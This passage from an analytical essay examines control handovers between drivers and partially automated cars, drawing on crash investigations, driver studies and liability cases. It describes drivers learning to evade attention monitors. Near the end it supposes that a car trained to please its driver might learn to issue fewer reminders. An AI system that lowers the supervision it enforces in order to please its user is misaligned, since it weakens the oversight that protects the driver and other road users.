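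The driver's real partners may instead be the people who designed and sold the car, who can make commitments and do so through it. But Klein and colleagues concluded from the example of Bob and Alice, whose friend arranged for one to follow the other home, that it is difficult to set up a Compact by proxy. An engineer does not know what a particular driver believes he or she has agreed to, and few drivers know exactly what the engineer has committed to.

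### Assistants or teammates

Some researchers conclude that people should stop calling machines teammates. Klein and colleagues discuss William Clancey's version of this objection. Clancey argued that the coordination between people and software agents is too shallow to be called "teamwork" or "collaboration", because the agents' goals are artificial. He thought true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project and not just a task, and he preferred to call the agents assistants.

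Cars illustrate Clancey's point. The driver may be on the way to a funeral or a first day at work, while the car has an address in its navigation system. Klein and colleagues give a similar example. A route planner can find the fastest or shortest route, but a nervous traveller may want the least confusing one, which depends on the roads and landmarks the traveller already knows.

They are sympathetic to Clancey and say few researchers would disagree with him about how different machines are from people. They keep the vocabulary of teamwork because it may help designers build automation that surprises people less often. They also warn against imitating human teams slavishly, as an engineer would imitate birds by insisting that an aeroplane must flap its wings.

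This argument defends the metaphor by its results, so it needs evidence of them. In the thesis that introduced the talking assistant Steeri, Jediah Clark concludes that it is better to design automation as a co-pilot than as a tool. But the experiment could not show which of Steeri's features drivers were responding to. The robot in the hose-fitting competition became easier to work with once its operator could see and edit the next step, though people would want the same from a good tool.

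A tool such as a hammer can be predictable and directable without sharing a goal with its user. If a car is also a tool, the driver still needs to know which mode is on, how long it will last and how to override it. The criteria still apply to the car, but as specifications rather than a partner's duties. Somebody else then has to make sure that the car gives notice before it stops driving. Regulation 157 does this by requiring a takeover request, regardless of whether a car can make promises.

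So the claim that driver and car are committed partners is probably false as it stands, but most of the case for the criteria doesn't depend on it.

### How the criteria help an opponent

The last step of the argument is weak for a different reason. Being able to see, predict and influence another party is useful to anyone who deals with that party, including an opponent. A tennis player uses all three abilities to win a point by watching how the opponent tosses the ball, anticipating a serve to the backhand and hitting a deep return that forces the opponent away from the net.

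A driver can use them against the car in the same way. Under Regulation 171, a glance of 200 milliseconds can count as re-engagement. Suppose that it also restarts the five-second count towards a request to look at the road. A driver could then read a phone for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 133 metres between glances. The driver would be watching the road for 4 per cent of the time and might never get a warning. By the three criteria, this driver understands the car unusually well, because he or she observes its monitoring accurately, predicts it to within a fraction of a second and controls when it intervenes.

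Predictability can also be a disadvantage, as the Dutch assessors recognised when they expected other drivers to cut in ahead of their cautious car.

The takeover experiments provide little evidence about such situations. Jediah Clark assumed in the thesis experiments that driver and car were working together, and acknowledges that this may not be true on real roads. The agreement to collaborate and common ground were "perhaps the least explored" of the ideas the thesis took from joint activity. Clark writes that some drivers "may fight the AV for control" because they don't fully understand how the vehicle works or what automation is good for.

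Better explanations might help those drivers, but a driver who understands the car perfectly may also work against it, perhaps because they are late and it won't go any faster. Simulator volunteers with nowhere to be are unlikely to do that. An experimenter could test the effect of different goals by paying half of the participants for a safe takeover and the other half for every extra page they read. If an early countdown helped the first group get ready but let the second group keep reading for longer, the same gain in predictability would have improved the first group's takeovers and worsened the second group's.

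The car's influence over the driver can cut both ways as well. Suppose that a driver obeys a share c of the car's requests and that a share p of the requests serve the driver's interests. If obeying a helpful request is worth 1 and obeying an unhelpful one costs 1, the average value of a request to the driver is

V = c(p − (1 − p)) = c(2p − 1)

Suppose a redesign raises obedience from 60 to 90 per cent. V rises from 0.48 to 0.72 if 90 per cent of the requests are helpful, but falls from −0.12 to −0.18 if only 40 per cent are. Making the car better at directing the driver magnifies the effect of its requests, whether good or bad.

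Drivers can protect themselves if they can tell which requests are worth obeying. Suppose the driver in the second case sees the reason for each request and therefore obeys 90 per cent of the helpful ones but only 30 per cent of the others. V becomes 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.3, or +0.18. These figures are invented, and the real harms are very unequal, because ignoring one genuine takeover request could be fatal. But the example illustrates why a design that makes drivers more likely to obey requests, without making the reasons for them more visible, could leave drivers worse off.

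### Which reading each criterion needs

Aligned goals matter more when one party acts for the other's benefit, such as by showing its own state, than when it acts for itself, such as by observing the other.

| Criterion | Possible even against an opponent | Requires some alignment, or an outside rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Observing and interpreting the other party | Showing one's own state honestly |
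| Predictability | Anticipating what the other party will do | Staying predictable, and giving notice before dropping out |
| Directability | Influencing the other party | Being open to direction |

The weak reading is enough for observability. A driver can believe the display as long as nobody who designed it gains by misleading them, and the car can treat a gaze at the road as a sign of attention as long as the driver isn't trying to fool the camera. Neither condition requires the driver or the car to take account of the other's goal.

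Predictability also requires a shared goal only in the weak sense of a commitment not to obstruct. People can often predict an opponent's actions from what the opponent wants, but such a prediction isn't reliable enough for a driver to read a book at 100 km/h. The driver needs an assurance that the car will not stop driving without notice, and a rule can provide it where the car cannot.

Directability does not require a shared goal when the driver directs the car, because the brakes work whatever the software was designed to achieve. Klein and colleagues describe something similar in software, where people can set limits, called policies, that the system enforces from outside the agent. Even a malicious or faulty agent has to stay within these limits.

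More can be needed when the car directs the driver. A driver who has time to check can choose to obey only the requests that make sense to them, so the weak reading is enough. At the roadworks, with 7.2 seconds left, a driver who has been reading has to act first and look for the reason afterwards. This is sensible only if the request serves a goal the driver has at that moment, which is to get past the roadworks unhurt. That requires the strong reading, though it need hold only for a few seconds and for one goal.

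Concluding that a car with better scores will have better transfers also requires a standard for "better". If the driver and car shared a goal, that goal could be the standard. If they only avoid interfering with each other, a transfer can be better for one and worse for the other, and someone has to decide whose interests count. An experimenter who counts crashes has already chosen a standard. Most drivers would accept that one, but they are less likely to accept a standard that rewards the car for interrupting them early and frequently.

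## Where driver, car and manufacturer want different things

Watching the road while the car steers is dull, and many drivers would rather do something else. They may also want to go faster or slower than the car does. The manufacturer decided in advance how fast the car may go and when it gives warnings, and it had to consider sales and lawsuits as well as safety. After a crash, the driver and the manufacturer can each gain by showing that the other was responsible.

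### Drivers who learn the warnings

In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes two month-long studies of how drivers adapt. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Its supervised system, Autopilot, checked their attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor did not detect the driver's hands, the car displayed a reminder and then added alarms. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

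The 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within three seconds. In 72 cases they responded too slowly and the warnings escalated, and 16 of those cases ended in a lockout, 12 of them involving the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent while escalations fell by 64 per cent. If both rates are per mile, the share of reminders that escalated fell by about 71 per cent (0.36 / 1.26 = 0.29). Drivers had learned how to respond to the sensor so that reminders didn't escalate, but around the time of each reminder they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers had become much better at supervising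 the car.

About half of the warnings went to drivers with at least one hand on the wheel, so more warnings doesn't necessarily mean less attention. IIHS also found the effect on safety hard to judge, because the lapses became shorter as well as more frequent. The study had 14 drivers and no group using a different kind of reminder, so it shows that people can learn a warning's timing within weeks, but not how many do.

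In the other study, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the car's supervised system on than with it off. The last of three groups did these things for more than 30 per cent of the time the system was on. Volvo's software changed between groups, and the last group was made up of frequent motorway drivers, so comparing the groups reveals little. Comparing each group's behaviour with the system on and off gives better evidence, although some drivers may have switched it on because they wanted to eat.

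Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Most had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, a test version of Tesla's system for city streets. Seventy-three said Autopilot made driving less work. Forty-six described failing to monitor it, and 15 mentioned letting their minds wander or falling asleep. Some had found ways to defeat the check that their hands were on the wheel. Some relied on Autopilot most when they were tired or, in one case, had drunk too much, and so were least fit to supervise it.

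FSD Beta had the opposite effect on 25 of them, who found it more work than driving because they had to be ready for its mistakes. Frequent failures keep a supervisor awake, but that doesn't justify building an unreliable system. The researchers recruited their interviewees through online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent were men, so the counts can't be treated as rates for all drivers. Some interviewees may also have fallen asleep without mentioning it.

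The conflict remains even in hands-free systems that track the driver's gaze, such as Cadillac's Super Cruise. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey in which 53 per cent of regular Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

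A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 shows how a gaze check can fail. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the hands-free supervised mode of BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, when it hit a stationary Honda in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and relied too much on the automation.

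According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the car warned the driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, during which the car travelled 167 metres. Even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. The driver looked away repeatedly and glanced at the road only briefly, though nothing suggests that this was deliberate. A driver absorbed in a map could avoid the warning in the same way as one who was trying to evade it.

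### Too slow for some, too fast for others

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, used the same 103 interviews to study why people switch these systems off. Some drivers found FSD Beta too timid. It crept forward at empty junctions, passed up gaps the driver would have taken, and obeyed traffic laws when the driver was running late. Others found it too bold, and one estimated that 90 per cent of their interventions were to brake because the car approached other cars too fast.

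Drivers often took over because of someone else's preference, such as when the driver behind them seemed impatient or the steering frightened their passengers. One driver's wife said that if it happened again with her in the car, they might as well get the divorce papers.

In one case, the car drove the way some drivers wanted but broke the law. FSD Beta used to roll slowly through some stop signs, as many Americans do. According to two interviewees, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, put an end to this. Both disliked the change, and one used the system less as a result.

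NHTSA has since opened a wider inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers an estimated 2.88 million Teslas and allegations that include driving through red lights. The agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in December 2025. Opening an inquiry does not establish a defect, but several of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees had already wanted the car to be less assertive, and described braking to stop FSD Beta from running a red light or a stop sign.

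In the second of the two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the driver wanted more speed. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia with a 45 mph limit. It hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and had probably been using her phone.

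Driving through roadworks at 72 mph instead of 45 saves about 30 seconds per mile but makes the braking distance about 2.6 times as long. The NTSB thought the car would have been more likely at 45 mph to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash. It listed Ford's design among the contributing causes because BlueCruise permitted such speeds even in roadworks. The car had a system for keeping to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

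### What the manufacturer gains

Mach-E drivers need a subscription to use BlueCruise hands-free. A customer who gets constant warnings has less reason to renew, so Ford has a commercial reason to give fewer. But the NTSB's report contains no evidence that Ford chose the five-second limit or the 20 mph allowance to sell subscriptions.

Ford did explain why, above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. It said that the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and that braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Tesla drivers' accounts support this concern. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees described a car that braked from 80 to about 40 mph for no visible reason and was nearly hit from behind. The driver then stopped using the system for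 about a month.

So Ford's choice may well have been reasonable, but the owner's manual didn't mention it. The manual said that drivers were responsible for watching the road, and it included a general warning that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system. A driver whose car had often slowed for stopped traffic at 50 mph could not learn from the manual that it would behave differently at 70.

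Manufacturers also use safety claims to sell cars. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted Full Self-Driving with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. The letter relies on a Reuters investigation, and the senator is asking for tougher oversight. Independent evidence that supervised systems prevent crashes is limited. NTSB cites an IIHS study in which Nissans and BMWs with supervised automation had no lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Those cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for current systems.

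Manufacturers also want data, but only up to a point. Driving data help engineers improve a system, and Tesla required FSD Beta users to share theirs. Crash data can also become evidence in court. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a supervised system was on, and the totals from July 2021 to December 2025 differ enormously:

| | Tesla | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports submitted | 2,439 | 35 |
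| How the company learned of crashes | 83% listed data sent by the car | Data sent by the car were the source for two reports at most |

Tesla submitted about 85 per cent of the reports of crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Differences in how much people use these systems, and how well they work, may explain part of this, but NTSB concluded that such crashes are probably underreported. A manufacturer that collects less information has fewer crashes to report, and so looks safer. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when NTSB called.

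A manufacturer can also leave drivers uninformed about the state of the car. NHTSA has upgraded an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility, after counting nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to TTNews, the regulator is concerned that the system does not detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras, and so does not warn the driver.

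### When blame passes with the wheel

A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. Blaming them protects the system's reputation at the expense of their own.

A takeover can do this in a few seconds. Some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees had suddenly been ordered to take over at once for no reason they could find, one of them while alone on a motorway in the middle of the night. If the car hits something four seconds after such an order, a driver who needed the average 2.7 seconds to respond is holding the wheel at impact but has been in control for 1.3 seconds.

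The best-known American court case fits Elish's idea only partly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a junction at about 62 mph, as Insurance Journal (2026) recounts. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, so he had far more control than the person in Elish's account.

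In August 2025 a jury nevertheless found Tesla partly liable, assigning a third of the fault to the company and two-thirds to McGee. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, after turning down a $60 million settlement. The company asked for a new trial, arguing that the verdict went against Florida law and common sense, and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom denied the request in February 2026.

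Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court, where in November 2026 it was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

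A manufacturers' association objects that the $243 million verdict against Tesla would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, whose members earn their living from such cases, answers that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

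In the IIHS study, people new to Autopilot were doing other things behind the wheel within a month, so McGee's kind of inattention was not a freak event. The manufacturers are right that no car can prevent all recklessness. Still, if a product makes a particular lapse more likely, it seems fair to ask its maker to design for that lapse and also to hold the driver responsible for it, and a jury can do both by dividing the fault.

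### Which criteria the cars met

Better observability, predictability or directability would have helped in some of these cases. In others, the car already met one of these criteria, and the driver made use of that.

| Case | Observability | Predictability | Directability | Why the transfer could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla drivers in the IIHS study | Partial: car detected force on the wheel, not attention | Met: drivers learned when reminders came | Met on the surface: drivers responded in about three seconds | Drivers answered the reminder and went back to what they were doing |
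| San Antonio | Partial: car tracked gaze, but a brief glance reset the count | Not met: manual did not explain the 65 mph limit on braking for stationary vehicles | Driver could brake; car gave no effective warning | Driver did not see any need to take over |
| Philadelphia | Not met: car could not distinguish a phone in the line of sight from the road | Not met, for the same reason as in San Antonio | Met for speed: driver could far exceed the limit | Driver's choice of speed reduced the time left for a takeover |
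| Interviewees in a hurry | Met: drivers could see the car hesitate | Met: they expected it to | Met: they pressed the accelerator or took over | Control passed easily, but for the sake of speed |
| Key Largo | Not met: driver was not looking at the road | Disputed in court | Met: driver could override the car | The override worked while the driver was looking for his phone |

Takeovers by the interviewees in a hurry best met the three criteria of observability, predictability and directability. Whether those takeovers were good depends on how the interviewees drove afterwards, and on whether the driver or a pedestrian crossing the road is judging.

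### Negotiating goals

In 2004, Klein and others listed goal negotiation as the seventh of their ten challenges for automation. When circumstances change, an automated agent must be able to negotiate with its partners which goals to pursue. Cars already allow a crude form of this through settings such as following distance.

Negotiating with the car would suit many of the interviewees. The car could offer to close a gap or to stay in its lane for the next five miles, which would avoid some takeovers that happen only because the driver objects to its driving etiquette. It would also have to remember the driver's answer. One driver using FSD Beta moved the car back to the right-hand lane twice, then switched the system off when it tried to change lanes a third time.

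Negotiation would do less for the San Antonio driver, who wanted to look at a screen, because a supervised car cannot do without a supervisor even for ten seconds. The car could suggest a voice search or a stop at the next exit instead. McGee would have had to start negotiating with the car before he bent down for his phone, and people rarely do that when they have just dropped something.

Ford's 20 mph allowance makes speed a negotiated goal, since the car proposes the limit and the driver chooses how far to exceed it. The drivers of the two stationary cars in Philadelphia had no say in that agreement. The rolling stops were also a compromise between driver and car that put other people at risk. Driver and car can settle questions of comfort between themselves, but someone else has to limit what they can agree on.

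### Cars that respond to the driver

Erin Chiou and John Lee want researchers to focus less on whether people trust automation to the right degree and more on how well automation responds to people, including when their goals conflict. A responsive car would adjust to what the driver was doing instead of waiting for a timer to run out.

The NTSB advised Ford to have the car add up short distractions over a longer period. Under the existing rule, a driver who looks away for 4.5 seconds at a time, with half-second glances at the road in between, never gets a warning. With a second rule that allowed no more than 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, the driver would get a warning after 11 seconds.

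Drivers could learn that rule too, but they could then look away for at most a third of the time, and never for more than five seconds at a stretch. Designers can't stop people from learning a rule, so they should choose one that still mostly works when drivers exploit it. Neither version would have worked in Philadelphia, where the driver could have held her phone in front of the road and the camera would have registered her as looking ahead. The NTSB wants Ford to fix that as well.

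A more sensitive monitor is likely to give more false warnings. Some drivers told Nordhoff and De Winter that they had received warnings because they were wearing sunglasses, or while they were paying attention. One, who had two of the five strikes that would remove their access to FSD Beta, complained, "I didn't buy a car to get a strike out". The car should at least show such drivers what it has detected, so that they can correct it.

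Responsiveness could also make matters worse. If engineers trained a car to please its driver, it might learn that a particular driver dislikes reminders and issue fewer of them. That would suit the driver and help the manufacturer's sales. Chiou and Lee's idea therefore needs an agreed minimum level of supervision that the car is not allowed to lower.

### Who has the last word

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan have used probability theory to argue that the human should not always have final authority, and that in some emergencies a machine should be able to act when the human has not.

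A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows why this may depend on what the car can detect about the driver. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the stationary objects within range is a vehicle in the car's lane. The sensors flag 95 per cent of these vehicles, but also 1 per cent of the signs, bridges and other objects. When they flag something, the chance that it is a vehicle in the lane is

P = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.087

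A car that braked every time would brake needlessly more than ten times for each real hazard, which is the problem Ford described. But the driver's behaviour is also evidence of whether a hazard is real. Suppose an attentive driver would already have braked for 95 per cent of real hazards. If such a driver has not braked, the chance that the hazard is real drops to about 0.5 per cent. If the driver is looking at a phone, the lack of braking is not evidence either way, and the chance remains 8.7 per cent.

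Suppose also that hitting a stopped vehicle is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. It should therefore brake for the distracted driver but leave the decision to the attentive one, who is still able to make it.

This would not necessarily have saved anyone in San Antonio or Philadelphia. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current sensors to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at that speed at night, so the car might not have braked even if it had the authority to. A lower speed would have helped more. NTSB wants BlueCruise to require automatic emergency braking, which drivers can currently switch off, and to allow less speeding.

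In the Philadelphia case, the decision to drive while impaired mattered more than the decisions made during the drive. The NTSB again called for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and to prevent or limit driving when they detect it. This would let the car overrule a driver who is unfit to be in control. A false positive could strand a sober driver, so the detector would have to be very accurate.

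In Key Largo, a rule that the driver's input always overrides the car's gave priority to the wrong input. Pressing the accelerator normally shows what the driver wants, but it is much weaker evidence when the driver isn't watching the road. A car that could detect this would have reason to brake even with the accelerator pressed.

Even if the car has final authority over speed, drivers can switch the system off, and some interviewees did so because it obeyed the law. A strict speed cap therefore leads the most impatient drivers to drive fast without assistance. That may still be better than letting them speed with assistance, since someone who is steering at least has a reason to look at the road.

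### Recorders and liability

An event recorder makes the transfer observable afterwards to people who were not in the car. In both Ford crashes, the records were incomplete. The BlueCruise module failed to record the San Antonio crash at all. In Philadelphia, it stored only the last two seconds before impact, or 65 metres of travel. The NTSB needed Ford's help even to establish that the automation was on.

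By design, the Philadelphia car did not record whether its speed-limit system was on or what limit it had detected, and both matter for the question of blame. If the system was on, it should have held the cruising speed to no more than 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in the 45 mph zone where the car was going 72. The system may have been off, which would point to the driver's choice and to Ford's decision to make it optional. It may also have been on but missed the temporary signs, which would point to a failure to read the road. The usual limit there was 55 mph, so the system would then have allowed up to 75. The driver might also have been pressing the accelerator.

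In 2024 NHTSA extended the period that ordinary crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not require them to store data about automation, which NTSB has been requesting since 2017. A useful recorder would store the active mode, the warnings, the driver's gaze, and inputs from both the driver and the car for long enough to cover the whole takeover. This record would make it harder for a driver or a company to shift blame with claims nobody can check, though it would not have made the San Antonio driver look up.

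Making the manufacturer liable while the car drives would give the company a direct interest in good transfers. The simplest version of this rule would cover only eyes-off driving, but every case in the table involved supervised automation, in which the driver is responsible throughout. The Benavides verdict held Tesla liable on other grounds, for defects in the product and for what the company told its customers. The award comes to about $84 for each of the 2.88 million cars in NHTSA's red-light inquiry. It may take repeated verdicts like this to change a design.

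Such a rule would also give the manufacturer a reason to hand over control early. If its liability ended the moment the driver took the wheel, a takeover request just before a likely crash would save it money, and the law would make the driver Elish's crumple zone. This could matter a lot, because in Wang and Zhou's recordings the gap to the car ahead was often most dangerous after the system had switched off.

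The remedy is to keep the manufacturer liable for a short period after the driver takes over. NHTSA's reporting order already uses such a period, since it covers a crash if the supervised system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before. A court could presume that the manufacturer was responsible for a crash within a similar time after the takeover, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 833 metres. The presumption would hold unless it was clear from the records that the driver had had time to understand the situation and then caused the crash. A driver who took over and immediately accelerated to 150 km/h would not be able to hold the manufacturer liable.
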